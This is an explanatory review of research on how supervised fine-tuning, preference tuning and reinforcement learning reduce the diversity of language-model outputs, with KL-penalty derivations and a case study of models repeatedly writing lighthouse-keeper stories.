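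For reasoning tasks, the evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning narrows outputs most. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) tracked the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds. During fine-tuning, single attempts became more accurate, but this chance fell quickly because the attempts converged on one line of reasoning and one final answer. Reinforcement learning did not restore the lost variety.

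### What each stage does inside a story

These studies all compare whole texts, whereas Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked at how stories move from sentence to sentence, using a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. They cut off human stories at points between 40% and 90% of the way through and had each checkpoint write five continuations. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

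To track a story's themes, they measured the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. This ratio is high when a writer stays on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when the distances are all about the same. They also converted the texts into embeddings that capture style but little of the content. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

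| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of jumps between sentences | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | n/a | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the smoothing of themes, and RL added nothing. Most of the fall in stylistic variation came at SFT, but the base model's style was six times as varied as the human writers', and much of that variation probably came from a lack of control. When Li and colleagues compared only the five continuations of the same opening, DPO reduced stylistic variation more than SFT did. Variation was still at 83% of the base level after SFT and dropped to around 40% after DPO. This is the best evidence that preference tuning can do more than SFT to make repeated answers alike, though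 it concerns style and not plot.

Training also changed the emotional content. An emotion classifier found conflict in about 47% of the base model's sentences, compared with 20% in the human continuations. After all the training, the figure was about 7.5%. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human continuations, so post-training overshot the human level on both measures. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT, but the model wrote few of the quarrels and surprises that usually drive a plot.

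The final model's continuations hardly differed in style, although the three human collections they continued clearly did. Continuations of *New Yorker* stories lost the most of the original style because those stories were furthest from the model's default. Li and colleagues measured only the text and did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

In their comparison, the base model received only the opening of a story, but the SFT and later checkpoints received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. Khoriaty and colleagues also changed the format between the base model and SFT. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the format separately and found that the chat version reduced variety further in the same finished model. Some of the effect these studies attribute to SFT may therefore come from the prompt.

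### How the data could explain the disagreement

SFT teaches a model to reproduce its examples, so a narrow set of examples should produce a narrow model, but a broad set need not. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measured the chance that two outputs match and compared it with the same chance in the data the model was meant to imitate. The two figures moved closer with more fine-tuning data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the number of models that supplied the training text and found that using several preserved more of the output's breadth.

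This would explain why Think lost so much variety at SFT, with only two main teachers, and why Instruct's broader data restored some of it. It could also explain the strong effect of DPO in OLMo 2. According to Ettinger and colleagues, OLMo 2's preference pairs came from a diverse pool of models, and a language model judged which answer was better. This can teach a model the judge's preferences. Think's pairs always compared answers from the same large model and the same small one, and by then Think had little variety left to lose.

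The order of the stages matters for the same reason. The first stage to supply a strong, one-sided signal will remove most of the diversity, so later stages will appear to remove little. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, showed that any of the usual methods can have this effect. They trained models towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. SFT, DPO and RL from preference data all made the trained side dominant, including on topics absent from the training. SFT did this within a small fraction of one pass through the data. As training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when the prompt told them to argue for the other.

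Fine-tuning examples may also be narrow because the model that wrote them was trained with RL. DeepSeek-R1 had already gone through RL when it wrote answers for Olmo 3's SFT data. If RL had narrowed those answers, Olmo 3 would lose diversity at the SFT stage, even though the loss began with DeepSeek-R1's RL. Comparing one model's checkpoints cannot separate this inherited narrowing from narrowing caused by SFT itself.

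Temperature, as well as data, affects how the loss of variety divides between stages. D K and Hatzel found that it changes the variety of stories much more at the SFT checkpoint than at the later ones. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, where the SFT checkpoint would look more uniform than at 1.0, and they checked the effect of temperature only on the base model. At 1.0, DPO's share of the loss would probably have been larger. However, Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and still found the largest drop at SFT.

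### What a 7-billion-parameter model cannot show

The Olmo 3 study followed one family of small models. Its Think and Instruct versions differ in their teachers, the kinds of request, the presence of written reasoning and their starting points. To isolate the effect of the teachers, researchers would have to train the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two models and once with answers from many, then apply identical DPO and RL stages to both.

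Model size could matter too. Larger models can learn more from the same examples, but it isn't clear whether that would preserve rare plots or make the favourite one easier to learn. Li and colleagues found that the narrowing persists in a 32-billion-parameter model, with DPO playing a bigger role on some measures. They also compared base and finished versions of models from three other families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Surprise and conflict declined in every case, but nobody can tell at which stage without the intermediate checkpoints.

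Outside researchers cannot directly compare the training stages of the most widely used assistants, because the developers do not publish base models or checkpoints from each stage. Reward training for these assistants may also rely much more on human preferences than Olmo 3's did. An RL stage that rewards the answers people prefer on open-ended requests could narrow a model far more than one that mainly rewards correct math and code.

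## Why does rewarding good answers concentrate a model on a few of them?

How much a reward stage narrows a model depends on how likely each answer was beforehand, how much the scores differ and how heavily the KL penalty is weighted. One formula combines these to give the target distribution of answers. Real training runs can narrow the model further because it learns only from the answers it samples.

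### The distribution that training aims for

Take a single request. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for an answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the answer's probability under the reference model, and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the model in training. RL with a KL penalty seeks the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

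To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Put this into $J$ and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to matching $\pi^*$.

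The target is easiest to read as odds. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model has three plots for a story about a river town: a ferryman (50%), a miller's daughter (30%) and a flood (20%). A grader gives the ferryman 0.8 and the other two 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap of 0.3 multiplies the ferryman's odds by $e^3$, or about 20, and his share rises from 50% to 95%. If the grader instead favours the flood by the same margin, its share rises from 20% to 83%. So a reward can concentrate a model on a plot that it did not favour before. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

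If the grader scores all three plots equally, the exponential factor is 1 and the shares stay at 50, 30 and 20, whatever $\beta$ is. Equal rewards neither add nor remove concentration, so if supervised fine-tuning has already raised the ferryman's share to 90%, it will stay at 90%.

A rarer plot becomes as likely as a more common one only when its extra reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. For the flood and the ferryman at $\beta=0.1$, that is $0.1\times\ln 2.5$, or about 0.09. With less extra reward, the ferryman remains more common, and with 0.3, the flood is eight times as common as the ferryman. Nothing in the objective favours an even balance between two good plots, so one occurs only by coincidence.

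### Is the objective itself to blame?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from these odds that the loss of variety is built into the target of training. They call a target multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they find that common settings prevent this. With $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally likely under the reference model. When correct answers all earn the same reward, as in mathematics, the target keeps the reference model's imbalance between them. Unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would not help, because the model would only match this narrow target more closely.

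Others have read the same formula as a guarantee of variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that a model trained this way cannot collapse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also lists preventing mode collapse as one reason for the KL penalty.

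The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little. An option with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still possible, and language models give every token some probability with or without a penalty. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows that possible options can still be rare in practice. When a prompt called for an even choice among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts the gap in the models' raw scores exceeded 14, giving odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve a gap of 14, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. These models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of RL.

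A better defence of the penalty is that developers can make it stronger. At $\beta=1$, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by only 1.35. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves show an artificial example in which two peaks survive at some values of $\beta$. But a strong penalty also preserves the reference model's poor answers. "Designed to collapse" is therefore a fair description of weak penalties and lopsided reference models, but too sweeping for the method as a whole.

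Researchers also disagree about how much the form of the penalty matters. The usual version, the reverse KL divergence, averages over the answers of the model in training. It heavily penalizes answers the reference model would hardly ever give, but only lightly penalizes dropping answers the reference model does give. The forward version averages over the reference model's answers and heavily penalizes dropping any of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the reverse version is part of the cause, and that developers have overlooked the alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues think the choice matters less than the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities. They show that the forward version also preserves the reference model's imbalance when rewards are equal.

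Their own formulas suggest that the choice between forward and reverse penalties can matter a great deal when rewards differ. With a forward penalty, the optimal probability of an answer $y$ is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two equally common answers with rewards 0.1 apart and $\beta=0.001$, the better one ends up 200 times as likely under the forward penalty and more than $10^{43}$ times as likely under the reverse penalty. Both optimal distributions have a single peak, but a thousand samples from the forward one would include the worse answer about five times.

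### The pull of familiar text

A request for a story or a joke may have many answers that are about equally good. If raters scored them equally, the formula would leave the reference model's proportions among them unchanged. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters instead favour the more familiar text, a preference they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed statements to be truer.

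Their model splits the reward into the true quality of an answer and a bonus for being likely under the reference model:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

When this goes into the formula for the optimum, $e^{\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}$ becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so that

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

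With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 5. If the three river-town plots are equally good, raising 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to the fifth power and rescaling gives about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The ferryman plot goes from half of the stories to nearly all of them, even though it is no better than the others. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 uses the same arithmetic, but here it applies to whole answers, and training has changed the weights to produce the effect.

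To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. People tended to rate the more typical answer, the one with the higher log-probability, as more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 for one model and 0.65 for the other. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in log-probability between it and the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly smaller, at 0.46 and 0.49.

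These values of $\alpha$ can't go straight into the exponent because they refer to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer were 200 tokens long, an estimate of 0.57 would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.003 in the formula. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponent would then be about 1.03, not the 6.7 given by direct substitution. The measurement establishes the direction of the bias, but how much the bias sharpens a model remains unknown.

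Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organised prose is probably both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for clarity. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four more preference datasets, where five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4, rather than a person, judged the answers.

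Typicality bias also cannot directly explain why the Olmo 3 models lost variety during supervised fine-tuning, before they were trained on any preferences or rewards. At most, it affected them indirectly, through the reward-trained models that wrote their fine-tuning examples.

### The same target without sampling

The formula also applies to preference tuning with DPO, which has no explicit reward and does not sample from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by reading the formula backwards. If $\pi$ is the optimum for some reward, that reward must have been

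$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

They combined this with a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$ is $\sigma(r(w)-r(l))$. Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two rewards counts, so the term with $Z$, which nobody can compute in practice, drops out. Training then minimises

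$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

averaged over pairs in which raters chose $w$ over $l$. Each training step is large when the model still ranks the pair wrongly, and small once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

Because the target is the same, small preferences grow in the same way. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the ferryman to the flood. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimum multiplies the ferryman's odds over the flood by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The tuned model would almost never write about the flood, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred it. DPO passes on raters' taste for familiar text in the same way.

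In practice DPO only approximates this target. The loss is computed from the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't directly constrain the probability of a plot that appears in no pair. How that probability changes depends on how the weight updates generalise.

### Why common answers move most

The optimum cannot explain everything that happens in RL. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. They used the ordinary method with a range of penalties and random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving a single answer. Most runs settled on 1, which the model initially preferred, but some settled on 2. At the optimum, equal rewards should have left the ratio between the two answers unchanged, so something in the training process must have concentrated the model further.

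Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the extra push to the way a model samples. They consider a simple learner that chooses among a few outcomes. Each outcome $i$ has a raw score $z_i$, and the learner converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$ by taking $e^{z_i}$ and dividing by the total (the softmax function). If training follows the average reward $\bar r$ uphill, each score changes at the rate

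$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The term in brackets, called the advantage, is how much better the outcome is than the learner's current average. The factor $p_i$ is there because the learner gets feedback only on what it samples. Two equally good plots have the same advantage, but the more common one gets more updates, which makes it even more common.

Suppose the ferryman and the miller's daughter each earn 1 and the flood earns 0. At the start the average reward is 0.8, so both good plots have an advantage of 0.2. The ferryman's score rises at a rate of $0.5\times 0.2=0.10$ and the daughter's at $0.3\times 0.2=0.06$. Following the equation onwards gives these shares:

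| | Ferryman | Miller's daughter | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| When the flood has fallen to 5% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| When the flood has fallen to 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| If the original ratio had held | 62% | 37% | 1% |

The daughter's story becomes less common even though it always earns full marks. With unlimited training, the ferryman's share would approach 100%, but more and more slowly, because the advantages shrink as the flood disappears. Real runs also sample randomly, so a plot that doesn't come up in a batch gets no direct credit from it. With few samples per request, this can eliminate a rare plot much sooner.

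Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which holds for training on reward alone. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and they accept that a well-tuned penalty can counteract the collapse. This pull may be weaker than developers intend. Software cannot add up the KL divergence over every possible text, so it estimates the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined the common ways of using these estimates. The method in GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, pushes the weights in a systematically different direction from the true penalty, so training does not optimise the stated objective. Putting the simplest estimate directly into the training loss has no effect on average.

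Many developers, including Olmo 3's, leave the penalty out. If every correct answer then earns the same reward, all mixtures of correct answers score equally well on the objective, and the mixture the model ends up with depends entirely on the course of training.

### Rewards only reach what the model tries

A model also has to produce an answer before that answer can be rewarded. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models trained from scratch on millions of simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. Players in the training games hedged at this point, and the models copied them closely.

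RL replaced the hedging with firmer choices. For a lock that rarely changes, the models' probability of switching after one failure, when it is still too early, fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. Both changes concentrated the models' choices on the action that earned more reward, rather than simply on the most common option, even though the key was the more familiar tool and won most of the games.

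The result was different when the hammer was rare. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the games, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL reduced its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts. If they all fail, none is better than average, so a group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt makes it and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning the switch when it could be expected to produce about 35 such groups. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had been too rare before.

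The kind of reward also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a delay, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. They also report that partial credit for getting closer can teach a model things it would almost never have said. A numerical score for a story can act as partial credit toward an unusual plot only if the grader gives more points to stories that come closer to that plot.

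### Convergence on one style of answer

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiments on which pattern becomes dominant, in *Echo Chamber*. They trained models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. It included general mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM has code solutions written by GPT-3.5, OpenMathInstruct1 has code solutions in another style written by Mixtral, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language written by a Llama model. They then applied RL with school mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

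A model with 150 million parameters and all three formats in its data switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the training problems. Most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct fell slightly by the end, so the model had lost some of its other ways of reaching an answer.

The more accurate format won in most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, but neither accuracy nor frequency alone determined the winner. One model, trained on OpenMathInstruct1 four times, began with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but RL shifted it towards TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's answers were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format took over. The second model finished with lower accuracy than the first.

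The formula for the optimum does not predict such complete takeovers. For any one problem, a weak penalty removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. A format's share should then depend on how common it was multiplied by how often it was right, so two formats that produce correct answers should both survive. The sampling feedback is one likely reason they did not. Another is that practice makes the leading format more accurate, which increases its advantage during training.

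Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some variety. TinyGSM's format still dominated, but some solutions in ordinary language remained. Accuracy on single attempts was about the same, and the success rate over 64 attempts held steady.

The format that came to dominate depended on the model's size. A model with a billion parameters and the same three formats in its data shifted to ordinary language, even though that was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM's format was more accurate. A milder method collects a model's correct answers, removes duplicates and fine-tunes the original model on them. It produced only a slight shift towards one format, but it also improved accuracy less.

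The most suggestive evidence about recurring habits comes from a model trained only on TinyGSM. Each TinyGSM solution starts with a comment that restates the problem, and at first the model varied the type of quotation marks around that comment. During RL it settled on one type, although the choice has no effect on whether an answer is correct. RL had therefore concentrated the model on a habit that earned no reward.

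### One winner, or one for each kind of problem?

Later work shows that RL does not always make a model use a single style for every problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards through the steps or backwards from the end, and each method suited one kind of problem. The supervised examples used the two methods at random, so after fine-tuning the model also picked one at random and solved about 80% of the problems.

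RL on longer problems raised accuracy to at least 95%, both when the result was missing and when the starting number was missing. The model had learned to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. When the researchers changed the mix so that 75% or 90% of the training problems suited the forward method, the share of forward solutions followed the mix. The model was still choosing its method by type of problem, though in the 90% case a count of the solutions alone might have suggested that the forward method had taken over. Models that had seen only one method never learned the other through RL, and their accuracy levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

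This fits the formula, which applies to each request separately, so each can have its own winning answer. In Echo Chamber one format could work for every problem, whereas here each method was clearly better for half of them. A storytelling model might tell everyone who asks about a river a story about the ferryman, and everyone who asks about a mountain a story about a lost climber. A measure that pooled all its stories would then hide how similar the stories for each request are.

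### From arithmetic to stories

Most of these experiments use mathematics, puzzles or fixed strings, where a program can check the answer and a format is easy to recognise. None of them tracks a plot or a metaphor through training. The narrowing could be stronger for stories. A reward model gives each story its own score, so exact ties are rare and the exponential in the formula acts on every small difference, including scoring errors. A plot can also be told in many ways, which receive different scores. Its share grows with the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those versions, and at a low $\beta$ the few best-scoring versions dominate that average. The winning plot could therefore be the one whose best version scores highest, even if its typical version is mediocre.

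A small experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing this on narratives. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests, with a reward model scoring its answers, and measured the variety of its answers to a separate set of creative requests. Two standard RL methods reduced semantic diversity by roughly 12%, from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of clearly distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, both within the margin of error. These declines are far milder than the collapse onto a single digit in their test with 1 and 2. The variety of wording increased, as it had in Olmo 3's stories.

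## Why do different models write about the same lighthouse keeper?

In April 2026, models from four developers set about half of their stories in or around a lighthouse. Developers use different data and different graders, so their models might be expected to settle on different plots. Hamilton and Mimno looked for the cause of this similarity and ruled out the simplest explanation, but they did not establish which of the others is right.

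### Eleven words

Hamilton and Mimno sent each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. Together they produced 20,000 stories, totaling 12.8 million words. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models to get the largest sample for the money, but they report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

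Another language model then listed the first names, settings and professions in each story. Hamilton and Mimno took the words that at least two of the four models used, ranked them by frequency, and identified 11 that came before a sharp drop: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one setting (lighthouse) and seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

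People outside universities had already noticed the pattern. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that the software engineer Daniel May saw Google searches for "Elias Thorne" spike in early 2026, after almost none before. May asked eight models for a ten-sentence story. IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) reports that four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, and two of those named him Elias.

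The IBM article also states that 88% of AI-generated stories feature a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne, which is wrong. The 88% covers all 11 words, and Hamilton and Mimno did not count surnames. Most of the Eliases came from a single model, as the number of uses per million words shows:

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
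| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

All four models often wrote about lighthouses, but three of them each favoured a different name, and Claude rarely used any of those names. An explanation therefore has to account for both the shared setting and the mostly different names.

The 88.3% is somewhat inflated, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the words from the same stories in which they counted them. That can't explain how often lighthouses appear in the models' stories. Only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum mention one. But those writers were responding to specific premises, and nobody knows how many stories would mention a lighthouse if thousands of people were told to write one without being given a premise.

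### One plot for 236 countries

Two stories about a lighthouse can have different plots, and stories with the same plot may not share any of the 11 words. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) studied plots in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, using prompts of the form "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They also requested 50 stories without specifying a nationality.

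The stories kept repeating the same plot. Someone who lives in a small town or comes home to it finds that the community is losing its traditions or faces a developer or a drought, and solves the problem by organising a festival or other shared event. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist teaches them the traditional dances. In a Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, the villagers paint murals and hold vigils, and a peace agreement eventually lets them go home.

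The details varied by country much more than the plot did. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train", including 14 called "The Last Train Home". Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are called "The Whispering Pines". Norwegian heroines usually meet a forest spirit, which American ones never do, but both tend to save the village by bringing people together. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot, in which the hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins a princess and half a kingdom.

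Rettberg and Wigers read the stories for four nationalities closely and sampled many others, but they did not count how many of the 11,800 follow the plot. They also used only one model and one form of request, and asking for a "Norwegian story" probably invites heritage and folklore. They included the word "potential" because the model often summarised existing novels without it in early tests. They ask whether the prompt caused the stories to be so similar, but the plot comparisons by D K and Hatzel, which used ten models and varied story requests, make it unlikely that the prompt is the whole explanation.

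### The search through the training data

If models copy what is common in their training text, lighthouse keepers should be common there. Hamilton and Mimno first compared the generated stories with 2,700 novels published from 2007 to 2021, which total about 287 million words. The name "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in the novels and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories, about 900 times as often. The rate in the amateur stories from Reddit was even lower than in the novels, at 1.25 per million.

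They next searched web text. Olmo 3 is the only one of the four models with public training data, so the search from here on covers only Olmo. To find stories among billions of documents, they trained a small program to recognise fiction. In the web fiction it found, "Elias" appears 4.0 times per million words and "lighthouse" 4.6 times, about as rarely as in the novels.

The last search was of the post-training data, where the program found 78,958 stories. "Elias" is much more common here, at 52.7 per million words, but still far less common than in the generated stories. About 3,000 of the stories, or just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. In a test on published books, about a quarter of the texts the program labelled as fiction were not fiction. Even if a quarter of the 78,958 are not stories, the share containing any of the words rises only to about 5%.

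The figure of 2,428 pools four models, and only Olmo learned from these data. Comparing Olmo's own stories with its post-training stories is fairer, and it makes the gap for "Elias" smaller. All rates are per million words:

| Word | Novels | Post-training stories | Olmo's own stories | Increase after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 3.9 | 21.7 | 85 | 4 times |
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 893 | 17 times |
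| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 6,626 | 61 times |
| keeper | 7.2 | 10.0 | 714 | 71 times |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 194 times |

The names were already unusually common in the post-training stories, but lighthouses were only about twice as common there as in novels. The training data are therefore a plausible source for the name Elara, but they leave most of the lighthouse's frequency in the models' stories unexplained.

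### Does frequency explain any of it?

Olmo clearly doesn't use these words about as often as its training stories do, so frequency alone doesn't determine its output. But the three names do keep the same order in both, with Elara the most common, followed by Elias and Mara. The gaps are much wider in Olmo's stories. Elara was about twice as common as Elias in the training stories but more than seven times as common in Olmo's. Elias was 2.4 times as common as Mara in the training stories but more than ten times as common in Olmo's. Raising the training rates to a power of about 2.7 would roughly reproduce both gaps, so training may have strengthened a preference that was already in the data.

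Three names are too few to establish a rule, though, and the professions don't follow it. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the training stories, but Olmo wrote "keeper" 2.6 times as often as "mayor".

A count over all the stories also doesn't account for the requests behind them. Post-training teaches a model which answer suits which request. Many of these stories are fan fiction. In an early version of the chat data for Olmo's RL stage, which had 57,819 samples, Ettinger and colleagues found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki and 1,243 of Monika, two characters from a video game. People who want a story about Natsuki will usually ask for her by name, so such stories teach the model little about what to write when a request is open-ended.

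The data may contain few answers to open requests, and lighthouse keepers may be common in those answers. A few thousand stories could then have a large influence without any special mechanism. Some evidence supports this. When Hamilton and Mimno sorted the post-training stories by topic, those with the 11 words appeared in every topic but clustered in generic fiction. They also made up 20.4% of the stories in one set of exercises on following several instructions at once, against about 3% of stories derived from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Hamilton and Mimno did not separate open requests from specific ones, so the idea remains untested.

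### Did graders prefer the familiar story?

Typicality bias, the graders' preference for familiar text, would explain how a small lead grows. It predicts more lighthouse keepers after each stage that uses preferences or rewards. At first sight, Hamilton and Mimno's counts by stage fit this prediction:

| Stage | Stories in the training data | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
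| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| RL | 3,408 | 10.9% |

But these percentages describe the training data, while the prediction is about what the model writes. The data for the three stages came from different mixtures of sources, so the percentage could rise even if no grader preferred lighthouses. For the RL stage, Ettinger and colleagues limited each named character in the chat data to ten appearances, to stop a few characters from dominating. That removed a lot of fan fiction, which by itself would raise the percentage of everything else.

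An RL dataset consists mostly of requests, some with a reference answer, so it is unclear which texts Hamilton and Mimno counted as RL stories. The 10.9% figure for RL therefore does not measure how often Olmo wrote lighthouse stories or how often such stories earned a high reward.

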